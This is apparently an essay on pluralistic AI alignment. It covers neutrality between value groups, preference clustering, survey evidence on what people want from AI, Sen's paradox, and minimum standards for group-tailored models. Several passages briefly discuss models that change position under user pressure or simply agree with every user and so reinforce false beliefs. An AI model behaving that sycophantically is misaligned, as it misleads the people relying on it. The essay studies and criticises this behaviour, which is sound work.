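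Raz's example is Uruguay, which had no ties with Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. Suppose Uruguay could supply something that is useful to both armies but that only one of them lacks. If withholding it counts as hindering that army, Uruguay must start supplying it to stay neutral. But most people would say that a neutral country must not supply one side in the middle of a war. Whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline, and Raz saw no rational reason to prefer one baseline to another.

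The daughter's model faces the same difficulty. Suppose ten times as much practical advice exists on choosing a care home as on lifting an old man safely at home. Adding the same amount of help for each choice leaves families who take parents in worse equipped, but adding more for those families treats the two choices unequally. The philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied to Raz that the warring parties' reasonable expectations determine the baseline, since neither had reason to count on Uruguay. Iwasa answers that reasonable expectations vary with people's assumptions. This answer seems stronger for AI models because people have had little time to form shared expectations of them.

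Staying out of a dispute can help the stronger side. Raz discusses a father who declines to intervene when his two children quarrel, knowing that the older and stronger one will win. Raz counts this as neutral but unfair to the younger child, and concludes that neutrality and fairness are different. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position favours the stronger side, so a model that refuses to answer isn't neutral. They add that there is no neutral midpoint, because moderate views are also a political position, and that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance.

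Iwasa offers an arithmetical version. If one citizen wants −4 of some good and another wants 6, a state can supply 1, which is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. The state could get closer to equal distances by supplying 1,000, but nobody wants that. This argument works only if the options lie on a single line. Answers to the daughter can vary in many ways at once, and three points that are not in a line always have some point equally far from all of them, though that point may be far from what anyone wants.

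Michael Perry argues that neutral politics cannot be justified neutrally, because any case for it favours one conception of politics over competitors such as theocracy. Iwasa agrees and extends the point to Rawls's overlapping consensus, which suits people better if their main beliefs are the shared principles.

### A rule for choosing the rule

One might hope to settle the baseline, or the number of clusters, by some higher rule. But people can disagree about that rule too. Philosophers know the problem from moral uncertainty, where Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, sets it out roughly as follows:

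1. A person who is unsure which moral theory is true needs a rule for acting under that uncertainty, such as following the likeliest theory or maximising expected choiceworthiness.
2. If she is unsure which of those rules is correct, she needs another rule for choosing between them.
3. If she is unsure at every level, no rule ever tells her what to do.

The argument assumes that a rule can bind her only if she believes it. Tarsney concludes that at least one rule must bind people whatever they believe about it, and proposes the enkratic principle, roughly that people should act in line with their own beliefs about what they ought to do. This stops the regress without declaring utilitarianism or any other moral theory correct, but it means accepting one rule that nobody can opt out of, which is what the critic of AI design objected to.

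Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, shows that the regress can also be harmless. If the rules give numerical scores and meet some fairly weak conditions, the scores converge at higher levels. Suppose two rules score an option at 0 and 10, two rules for combining those scores give 4 and 6, and two rules at the next level give 4.8 and 5.2. The scores are converging on 5, and the person can act on that score without finding the final rule.

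That result applies better to one uncertain person than to a hundred people who disagree. The 60 users who want the care home aren't uncertain, so there may be no credences to average. Letting the users choose the rule doesn't help either. Suppose the 100 users from the earlier example choose between majority vote, which leads to the care home, and the worst-off rule, which leads to paid help. If they decide by majority, the 60 will pick majority vote, but if they decide by looking after whoever fares worse, they will pick the worst-off rule. The outcome still depends on which rule they use to make the choice.

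Attempts to measure pluralism face the same regress. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, propose scoring whether a model changes its position for good reasons or only because a user insists. A scorer needs a standard for what counts as a principled change, and they acknowledge that people with different outlooks contest this. They suggest making the evaluation pluralistic too, which makes sense, but somebody would still have to choose the evaluators.

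### More and less neutral

Fisher and colleagues accept that perfect neutrality is impossible and reply that developers can approximate it. They quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality between conceptions of the good, which makes Raz an awkward source to cite here, but the reply does not depend on him.

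Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate neutrality, including refusing to answer, setting out all the reasonable views and labelling an answer's bias. None does well on all five of their criteria: usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control. Two of the eight conflict directly, because one has the model give everybody the same answer and the other has it reflect each user's outlook. "More neutral" therefore has no meaning until someone picks a measure. Vishwarupe and colleagues would not pick reflecting each user's outlook, because a model that agrees with each user in turn shows each of them only their own view, and is pluralistic only across all the conversations together.

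Once people have agreed on a measure, such as equal approval, some arrangements are more neutral than others, and the difference can matter a great deal. Proving that some bias is unavoidable does little to show how large it must be. Dai and Xiao point to a similar case in research on algorithmic fairness. A theorem shows that three common definitions of fairness cannot all hold exactly, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. But when researchers allowed small disparities, they found many models that came close to meeting conflicting definitions. Their tests on 18 real datasets suggested that the conflict is smaller in practice than the theorem implies.

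### Unavoidable choices and concealed ones

A developer has to choose a base model, prompts and a number of clusters, but can disclose those choices. Mohammadi and colleagues report that the usual measure favoured two Spanish clusters, explain why they used three, and show how the groups change without one of the features. A reader who disagrees with their choices has the information needed to challenge them. Fisher and colleagues likewise say that their list of political questions that deserve a direct answer is subjective. The list includes questions about the rights in the United Nations declaration, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, set out several views on about 69% of those questions. Readers who think some of the rights are open to dispute can object to the list.

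Disclosure has limits. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" for AI systems, but they also cite research in which people who knew about a model's bias could still be swayed by it. The daughter can't cluster the annotators again herself, so she can challenge a choice only if she can ask for different treatment or if someone with access to the data can test it for her. Developers also can't disclose what they don't know, and it took a dedicated study to trace the difference between "Love" and "Freedom" to the base models.

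The best remedy for unknown defaults is probably to change a decision and see who is affected. A developer who repeated the two-topic clustering with the prompt mix reversed would find that ten of the 100 people changed groups, and those ten are the people to ask about what the system gets wrong.

The same test helps answer the claim that an unavoidable choice must favour somebody. Every country has to decide which side of the road people drive on, and neither choice favours a religion. Patten answers the point about reasons in a similar way. The United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship, and it can treat the two countries neutrally even though its motive isn't neutral. Patten's own case for state neutrality openly relies on a liberal value, that people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own conception of the good, and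 it doesn't extend neutrality to conceptions that would deny others that opportunity.

Equal treatment of this kind may still disappoint a small group. Patten imagines a public field that any team may book. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket, so the cricketers never have enough players for a game. Patten thinks the authority that runs the field has still treated both groups equally. A small group that gets a poor model because the group has little data is in a similar position. Whether it has a complaint depends on whether the developer promised equal access or equally good advice.

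The critic is right that every arrangement rests on choices that nobody's preferences can settle. But this is equally true of the arrangement the critic would prefer, and of having no AI model at all, so it isn't a reason to reject any one of them. The claim that every choice favours a group needs evidence, in each case, of who loses. The critic can fairly accuse a developer of concealment if it sorts people without saying how, and publishing the method partly answers that charge.

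The objection is harder to answer when it concerns people who fall between the groups. It applies most strongly to separate models, because someone has to choose the number of clusters and place people in them. A shared model also needs annotators, prompts and a base model, but it doesn't require those two decisions. The ten people in the example would have done better with a shared model than with either group's model. How serious this problem is depends on how many real people are like them.

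## Whether stable preference groups exist

How well separate models serve people depends on how well group membership predicts what they want. Suppose a developer builds one model for religious users and another for an equal number of secular users, and each model recommends what most of its group would choose. If 90% of religious users and 10% of secular users would take in their father, one user in ten gets advice they would not choose to follow. If the figures are 66% and 34%, about one in three does. At 55% and 45%, the separate models suit 55% of users, hardly better than the 50% that a single model would suit by giving everyone the same answer.

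Two models can therefore treat two groups equally and still be unfair to many individuals in both. Group membership also has to be stable. If people move between groups from one topic or one week to the next, the developer is grouping them by temporary moods rather than lasting preferences.

### What people want from AI

PRISM is a public dataset of surveys and chatbot conversations that researchers collected in late 2023 from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers across 75 countries. One question asked participants to describe, in a few sentences, how an AI model should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of replies, followed by being friendly and caring at 23%, and usefulness and politeness at 22% each.

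People who asked for truth did not all mean the same thing. Some wanted to hear every side of a question so they could make up their own minds. Others wanted expert consensus or peer-reviewed findings, and a few wanted unpopular facts they thought political correctness was hiding. One participant asked a model about the safety of COVID vaccines and considered its accurate replies propaganda. A developer who grouped people by the values they name would put all these people in one group.

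On other matters, people asked for opposite things. About 15% mentioned whether an AI system should seem human, and of those, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. About 11% mentioned guardrails, with 65% of them in favour and 23% against. These figures are rough because participants wrote whatever came to mind, so leaving a value out doesn't mean rejecting it, and because two people who coded the same replies agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

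Petrova, Gordon and Blindow studied people's choices instead of their statements in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026). For their HUMAINE project, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to two unnamed models side by side and picked the better one. The project covered 28 models, and a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

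This suggests that developers who worry only about political differences are missing a larger one, at least in ordinary conversation. But ranks are a poor measure of how far apart people are, because many of the models had almost equal scores and a small difference in taste could move one of them several places. Participants also chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have been judging different kinds of conversation.

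*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. For most prompts, two answers expressed contrasting values, either traditional and secular or security and self-expression. A third was balanced, and the fourth was a model's ordinary reply. The researchers averaged each person's choices into a score for each of the two contrasts. In every country, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations, such as traditional and security-minded. But the scores had a single peak near the balanced position, with no gap between groups.

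A single peak is a problem for anyone who wants to build two models. A clustering algorithm set to find two clusters will still return two, but the boundary between them will run through the middle, where scores are most concentrated. People near the boundary will have more in common with those just across it than with those at the far end of their own cluster. Some of the spread in scores is probably also due to chance. Someone who picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular answers to seven prompts would typically score about 0.15 away from the middle on a scale from 0 to 1.

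The survey doesn't rule out separate camps on narrower questions. A person who makes traditional choices about family and secular ones about work gets a middle score, even if opinion about family is sharply divided. Groups can also stay hidden because models don't offer them the answer they want. The default English answers of 21 models matched only 41% of people's preference scores, and a set of four ordinary answers from a model included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%. The researchers used that method to collect the 233,319 comparisons in their Community Alignment dataset.

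### How much a group label explains

Statisticians measure how well a label predicts people's answers with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation that lies between groups:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

η² is 0 if knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their answer and 1 if it predicts the answer perfectly. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. If 66% of one group and 34% of the other say yes, η² is about 0.10, because each group's average is 0.16 from the overall average of 0.5, and 0.16² is about a tenth of the total variance of 0.25. If the shares are 90% and 10%, η² is 0.64.

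*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculated η² for real people from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and only about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. The 10% figure is roughly the 66–34 case, although the survey has more than two political groups and many of its questions have more than two answers. About nine tenths of the variation in attitudes to gender roles was among people with the same political label, even though most people would expect politics to matter a great deal on that subject.

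Labels such as gender also explain little of what people ask of AI. Among the PRISM participants, men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for a friendly, caring system. If half the participants were men, even this clear difference accounts for only about 2% of the variation in who asked. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, gender, politics, income and education explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. But it also notes a growing number of studies in which demographics explain a significant portion of disagreement.

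These findings conflict less than they seem to. Groups can differ on average, as Ali and colleagues found, even when most of the disagreement is between members of the same group. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) also points out that several of the favourable studies showed demographics improving predictions without checking whether knowing only which individual was answering would do as well.

A stricter test is whether a label helps predict a choice the system hasn't seen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, applied this test to the PRISM ratings. A pooled model, fitted to everyone's ratings, ranked pairs of new answers correctly 65.8% of the time. Adding people's demographics and experience with AI lowered this accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. The most useful personal information, comments people had written about their other conversations, raised it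 by only 0.13 points. A better pooled model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

### Across topics and over time

Most of Stray and colleagues' participants mixed liberal and conservative positions, so people grouped by their answers about immigration may disagree about how to care for an old parent. Preferences about style also depend on the topic. PRISM participants generally preferred longer answers, especially in conversations about controversial subjects.

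Chen and colleagues also looked for preferences that persist across a person's conversations by estimating how much weight each participant gave to features such as length, lists and refusals. People differed in lasting ways, especially over length. But when the researchers randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately for each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.021.

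The differences may still be real, because a median of six conversations per person was too few to detect them. When the researchers simulated people with stable differences of the size they had estimated, and gave them the same number of conversations, the correlations were at most 0.044. A developer would still be sorting new users largely by chance. These were mostly preferences about style, though, and a firm belief about family duty might become clear within a few conversations.

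Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants after two years for *PRISM-X*. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is encouraging, but people can easily keep agreeing that a model should be truthful and polite, and such words had several meanings to begin with.

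The returning participants also compared a model tuned to their own earlier ratings with one tuned to everyone's pooled ratings. When shown first answers from four models, they chose the individually tuned one 31.8% of the time and the pooled one 28.5% of the time. After full conversations, the two did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first. Both beat the untuned model, so most of the benefit came from training on varied feedback rather than from individual tuning. Chen and colleagues found no gain when they trained a model on the participants whose stated priorities were most similar to the user's, although group tuning might in principle do better than individual tuning because it combines more data.

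Moral judgments also change, even within days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They repeated six of the choices twice in every session, and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. People changed their answer to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case was hard.

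Instability of that size is enough to make clusters unreliable. Suppose a developer assigns people to one of two clusters by the majority of three choices, and each choice has a 20% chance of differing from the person's usual view. About 10% of people will end up in the wrong cluster. If the developer repeats this two weeks later, nearly a fifth will appear to have switched clusters, although nobody's usual view has changed. If the chance is 6% per choice, only about 1% will end up in the wrong cluster.

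Some participants' choices changed as they seemed to settle on a simpler way of deciding that used fewer facts about the patients, while others' choices varied without any clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but a record of choices alone doesn't show what caused a change.

People seem to have lasting preferences, but they don't fall neatly into groups, and the usual labels predict their preferences poorly. A preference group is more plausible when it concerns one question, such as where an old father should live, than when a developer expects it to cover everything its members might ask.

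### Caricature and flattening

Language models often treat groups as far more uniform than they are. In the benchmark behind *When Synthetic Users Fail*, published in July 2026, four models answered survey questions as people with given demographic profiles. Political views explained 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers about gender roles, compared with about 10% among real people. For confidence in banks, they explained up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 1.5% among real people. For the two equal groups, the gender-role results correspond to a 66–34 split among real people and roughly a 90–10 split in the models' answers.

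The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama. Newer models may do better, but the larger models in this set exaggerated the differences between groups at least as much as the smallest. None predicted individuals' answers better than a table listing the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. A developer who used simulated group members instead of real annotators would therefore greatly overestimate the need for separate models.

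Other researchers report the opposite fault. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, asked GPT-4 and three Llama models for various groups' views on abortion and unauthorised immigration, and found that minority opinions within the groups were scarce or missing. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that models often gave similar answers when playing groups that strongly disagreed in reality. On a task about the appeal of websites, the correlation between real and simulated disagreement was −0.37 for GPT-4o. Longer descriptions did not help, and adding education, decision style and background to age and gender made one model's internal representations of different people more similar.

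Li and colleagues suggest that both faults could come from training that rewards correct guesses, which pushes a model towards each group's most common view. Suppose 66% of a group would take the father in, and the model earns credit whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen member. It would match about 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²) if it gave the two answers in their true proportions, but 66% of the time if it always gave the majority answer.

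The difference between groups then grows if their majorities disagree and disappears if they agree. If 66% of one group and 34% of another would take the father in, the model answers yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second, and a gap of 32 points becomes 100. If the shares are 80% and 60%, it answers yes for everyone in both groups, and the gap of 20 points disappears. In both cases, the model's answers leave out the minority within each group. A researcher who measures the gap between groups will report caricature in the first case and flattening in the second.

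This is probably not the whole explanation, because how a developer describes a group to the model also matters. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) compares several ways to give models a persona from a particular country. One method exaggerated the differences between countries in 33 of 36 combinations of country and model, while another understated them in 33 of 36. Training also has an effect. According to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), tuning models on cultural data brought their answers closer to those of the matching human groups but made the answers vary less between cultural personas.

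### What a fair test would measure

A developer who checks a model only against the whole population could miss all of these faults. Wu and Bodhwani's model that swaps the figures for two groups of equal size would pass this check, as would two others that make different mistakes. The percentages are the shares of people who would take the father in.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Whole population | η² |
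|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.36 |
| Model that swaps the groups | 20% | 80% | 50% | 0.36 |
| Model that gives each group's majority view | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1 |
| Model that ignores groups | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The model that swaps the groups is wrong by 60 percentage points within each group. Its η² is also correct, so a developer who checked only for exaggeration would pass it too. The swap doesn't change the total because the groups are the same size. If group 1 made up 60% of the population, the true total would be 56% and the model's would be 44%.

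A test therefore has to compare the model's answers with those of enough real members of each group on the same question. If 66% of a group would give a particular answer, an estimate from a sample of 25 members is typically off by about 9 percentage points. Dividing people by age, sex and religion at once can leave only a handful in each group.

The test also needs to include the model's default answer, given before anyone tells it which group it is serving. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a model can respond strongly to a label without becoming more accurate. Suppose a model recommends the spare room 50% of the time by default and 95% for a group in which 66% would choose it. The answer has moved in the right direction, but the error has grown from 16 percentage points to 29, so the default would have served the group better.

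Some of the questions should be ones on which the groups agree, since a model that reports a difference there is relying on a stereotype. Rare answers need a separate check. If 70% of a group would take the father in, 20% would pay for help and 10% would choose a care home, a model that gives 70%, 30% and 0% is off by only 10 points overall but leaves out the view of one member in ten.

Clusters found by an algorithm need more evidence than groups defined in advance, because different sets of groups can produce identical comparison data. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether the same clusters appear in a new sample, whether they predict answers to new questions, and whether they add anything beyond a simple description of a person or a few of that person's earlier answers. Before a developer calls a cluster "traditional families", people should confirm that the name fits.

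None of this shows that a group's model suits the individuals in it. To find out, the developer has to test the model on choices the members haven't yet made and compare it with a good pooled model. The developer shouldn't expect a perfect score, because people's own judgements aren't fully consistent. When Kirk and colleagues compared participants' ratings of four models with the same participants' rankings of them, the favourite was the same 69% of the time. GPT-4o, given each participant's profile and conversations and asked to answer as that person, picked their favourite 40% of the time, which is only about a third of the way from the 25% expected by guessing to that 69%.

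## Which disagreements can be handled separately

Giving each group its own model settles a disagreement only when the effects of each group's answer stay within that group. Even a model that predicts a group's preferences perfectly can give advice that affects people outside it. If a woman asks for a prayer to say before visiting her father, nobody else has much reason to care which answer she gets. But her father has reason to care if she asks how to persuade him to give up his flat.

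### Who lives with the answer

Groups with different values can use separate models without conflict when a request concerns almost nobody except the person asking, such as a request for a fast-day recipe or a story to read in bed. A religious model and a secular one could also advise two patients differently about whether to accept a risky operation. Each patient would get advice she can use, and neither answer would limit the other's choice.

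Other answers affect people who did not ask for them. Suppose an employer uses a model to screen job applicants. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt described getting a job through connections as extremely widespread or quite common. A model tuned to local employers might help an employer hire a cousin over a better-qualified stranger. Giving applicants their own model wouldn't help the stranger, because the employer's model does the screening. Advice about raising children is similar. According to UNICEF figures that Kazeev and Phan quote, about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A model built for those parents would satisfy them, but any harm would fall on their children.

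Some disagreements about online moderation can be handled separately by giving each reader a filter, so that one group sees swearing and another doesn't. This works for posts that merely offend the person reading them. It fails when someone publishes a woman's home address, because her filter doesn't stop other people from seeing it.

Finally, some decisions bind everyone at once. A council with 20 subsidised care places could run two models, one favouring applicants who have no family nearby and one favouring those who have waited longest. It would then have two lists for the same 20 places. Giving each list ten places is itself an aggregation rule, so the council would still have to choose a rule. The same can happen in a family. The daughter's model helps her argue for the spare room and her brother's model helps him argue for the care home, but their father can live in only one of them.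 Separate models leave the family, rather than the developer, to resolve the conflict, with both sides better prepared to argue.

A developer can't sort requests by topic alone. Advice on diet is private when an adult asks about her own meals, but it affects someone else when she is cooking for her diabetic father.

### Sen's two readers

People may also object to an answer that doesn't affect them, simply because they dislike how someone else lives. Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) showed that with such preferences, respecting private choices can conflict with respecting unanimous wishes.

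In Sen's example, two people, Prude and Lewd, could read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would be even more pleased if Prude had to read it.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
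| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Now try to pick an outcome:

1. If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide. That rules out "nobody reads it".
2. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude should decide. That rules out "Prude reads it".
3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it". That rules out "Lewd reads it".

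No option is left. The third step uses the Pareto principle, which says that society should not choose an option if everyone prefers another available one. Sen proved that no rule can satisfy this principle for every possible set of preferences and also give at least two people the final say over one private matter each.

The two readers could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) argues that rights people can give up in this way are compatible with both liberal principles and the Pareto principle. Two neighbours might reach such an agreement, but it is hard to imagine millions of users negotiating one.

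The same conflict can arise between groups that already have separate models. Suppose each of the 100 users gets a value of 1 if their own group's model recommends the arrangement they believe in, and a further w if the other group's model recommends it too. The 60 believe in the care home and the 40 in the spare room.

| What the two models recommend | Value to each of the 60 | Value to each of the 40 | Total |
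|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own answer | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| The care home to everyone | 1 + w | 0 | 60 + 60w |
| The spare room to everyone | 0 | 1 + w | 40 + 40w |
| The other group's answer to each group | w | w | 100w |

If nobody cares about the other model's answers, w is 0 and separate answers are clearly best. If w is above 1, every user would prefer the last row, where both groups get advice they reject, to the first row. This is Sen's paradox again, and it arises only if people care more about strangers' families than their own.

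But a much weaker interest in other people's lives is enough to undermine separate models. Once w passes two thirds, recommending the care home to everyone gives a higher total than giving each group its own answer. With 95 users on one side and 5 on the other, the threshold drops to about 0.05. The smallest groups have the most to gain from their own model, but a mildly disapproving majority can also outweigh them most easily.

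*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Sen's theorem to training on human feedback. Mishra concludes that no democratically trained model can respect every user's private preferences, and that developers should therefore build models for specific groups. The theorem doesn't fully support this, because it shows only that no rule works for every conceivable set of preferences. Some rule might still work for the users a company actually has.

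Mishra's example doesn't produce the paradox either. Two people rank three statements about whether a political party is fascist, and letting each decide between one pair leads to the statement that it is not. One of them ranks that statement first, so they can't both prefer another. More importantly, the theorem still applies when each group has a separate model. Giving each group the final say over its own answers means accepting that everyone might sometimes prefer a different arrangement.

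### Preferences about other people's lives

Sen's paradox arises only when people have preferences about each other's private choices, so one response is not to count those preferences. Howard Chang quotes the best-known version of this response, by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin distinguishes a *personal* preference, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from an *external* preference, about what other people get. His example is a white applicant to a law school that excludes Black students. The applicant might favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for Black people, which is an external one.

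Leaving out external preferences sets w to 0, so each group keeps its own answer. Discounting them is not enough because, as Howard Chang points out, a large enough majority can still outvote its victims if hostile preferences have any weight.

Dworkin described counting external preferences as a form of "double counting", because a person's chance of getting what she wants would then depend on how much other people respect her way of life. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring these preferences is "undercounting", which denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang thinks that calling it double counting assumes what Dworkin needs to prove, though Chang adopts the distinction for other reasons. Dworkin also argued that a theory committed to equal treatment can't be neutral about a Nazi's wish that some people's preferences count for less. Chang objects that this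 reasoning would exclude any preference based on a rival political theory, including one as egalitarian as Rawls's.

A strict version of Dworkin's rule also excludes too much of ordinary life. It would exclude the daughter's wish for her father to be comfortable, because that is a preference about what somebody else gets. Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, avoids this by counting people's concern for family and friends and excluding only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that our duties to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. In his view, someone with malicious wishes still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality".

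This narrower filter fails in the case that matters most here, because people who want every model to teach that children must take in their parents are mostly not malicious. They may want other people's fathers to be well looked after, so Harsanyi would count their preference and w would stay above 0. To separate malice from concern, the developer would also need to know people's motives, which a record of their choices between answers doesn't contain.

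Dworkin's rule would exclude the preference, but this would sacrifice some neutrality. A group that wants to settle family duty for everybody loses its main wish, as it does under Nozick's framework. The rule rests on the claim that other families are none of the group's business, which the group denies. For private answers the loss seems acceptable, because otherwise the size of the majority would determine whether a minority may have advice it can use. The father's wish to stay in his own flat still counts as fully as his daughter's wish to keep her job, because it is a preference about his own life.

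### Members who disagree with their group

If outsiders have no say over a group's model, insiders decide what it recommends, and some insiders have more power than others. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, sees a tension between promoting women's equality and preserving cultural groups. Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, sets out her case before arguing against it. Okin holds that many of the minority cultures that claim group rights are more patriarchal than the society around them. Women in such a culture may be better off if it changes, so protecting it as it stands can protect men's power over them. Men exercise much of that power informally at home, so a group can look liberal from outside and still treat its daughters as inferior.

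Kukathas agrees that the two aims conflict and sides with the groups, but offers them less than most of their defenders do. He thinks a group has no right to subsidies, legal exemptions or even survival. The state leaves it alone, and its leaders have authority only as long as members put up with them, because anyone may leave.

Okin raises three objections to that position. Leaving groups alone leaves their elites in charge. Women may put up with a practice because they have learned since birth to think of themselves as inferior. And families can make it extremely hard for a daughter to use her formal rights.

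Kukathas largely accepts these as facts but argues that state intervention would be worse. He argues that people who can capture power in a small community are well placed to capture it in a government, and that treating women's stated wishes as the product of conditioning takes away their voice. He cites Australia, where governments that mostly meant well took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and put them in white foster homes. The policy caused lasting trauma, and such efforts began to end only in the 1970s.

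The reply is Bader's point about Nozick's communities, that staying proves little if leaving is too hard. A British court can annul a forced marriage, but the bride first has to act against her own parents. Okin also criticises religious schooling that prepares children for only one kind of life, since an adult with no other skills can hardly leave. Kukathas admits that a bride who obeys out of respect and a sense of duty is in an even worse position than one who can run away, and doubts that the state can do much for her. Okin seems right about how hard it is to leave, but that doesn't refute Kukathas's warning about trusting the state to step in.

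Developers who build a model for a group face the same dispute. Suppose the 40 users who favour taking a father in are 20 men and 20 women, and the developer asks them whether the daughter, rather than the son, should do the caring. Eighteen of the men and eight of the women say yes. With 26 of the 40 in favour and the training strength β at 5, the group's model will give that answer about 96% of the time, although most of the women disagree. If community leaders wrote the model's principles instead, its answers might reflect this view even without majority support.

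A member who disagrees can probably leave a model more easily than she can leave a community. She can open another assistant on her phone without losing her family, friends or faith. This makes Kukathas's reply stronger for AI models than for cultures, provided that she knows about the alternatives, can use them in private and can take her notes with her. A teenager whose parents manage her account lacks that freedom, as does a wife whose husband reads her messages. Developers can offer private conversations and a visible way to switch models without judging what any group teaches. Some groups will object even to this, because they don't want their members to see alternatives. But members' freedom to leave is the main reason for thinking that they accept the model, and a developer who gives in to these groups removes it.

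### A floor under every group's model

Being able to switch models doesn't protect people who never chose one, such as a child whose parents ask how to punish him. They need a limit on behaviour that applies to every group, whatever it prefers.

The minimum standards that Kazeev and Phan propose are one such floor. The goal is competence, meaning solving the user's actual problem, but the system may not violate accuracy, honesty or lawfulness to get a better result. If no answer satisfies all three constraints, it declines. Beyond these standards, models can adapt to local language, manners and holidays. They can also adapt their recommendations where values differ and no outside benchmark shows that one side is right. Kazeev and Phan include care for elderly people in this category. They call advice incompetent if it ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age, so a model that recommends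 the spare room and one that recommends a care home could both meet their standards.

Besides bribery, their floor excludes fabricating evidence and evading the courts, even where many people regard these as normal. It also excludes well-meant lies. They would let a model draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. By the same reasoning, the model could perhaps help a family delay telling a father that he is dying, but it could not tell him that he is recovering.

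One objection is that these standards come from a particular culture, roughly that of the Western Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan accept that they argue from within a tradition, but reply that each standard has a test other than popularity. Accuracy can be checked against reality, competence against results, honesty against the model's own estimates, and law by whether it is applied predictably. They say a population's views on gender roles have no such test.

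The reply works well for facts, such as the dose of a heart medicine. It works less well for the cases Kazeev and Phan use to show why a floor is necessary. They report that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so requiring lawfulness doesn't rule it out there. Requiring competence may not rule it out either, because on their account the user's goal determines which results count, and a parent's goal may be obedience. They also note that 67 countries criminalise consensual gay sex, and a government could apply such a law predictably.

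Kazeev and Phan do mention that safety limits on lawful but harmful answers would remain. Those limits must provide most of the protection for people who aren't users. To protect the child, they therefore need to include an explicit rule against helping users harm others, and no benchmark supplies one. The rule is a moral commitment, and parents who believe they have a duty to punish their children will reject it. A developer can defend it without calling it neutral, since the child cannot turn down the advice.

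### Models that agree with everyone

Even a model that meets a minimum standard can tell each group, or each person, only what they already believe. Kazeev and Phan cite research showing that repetition can make false statements feel truer, so a model that repeats a user's mistake may strengthen their belief in it. Shared values can become more rigid in the same way if nobody hears a good argument against them.

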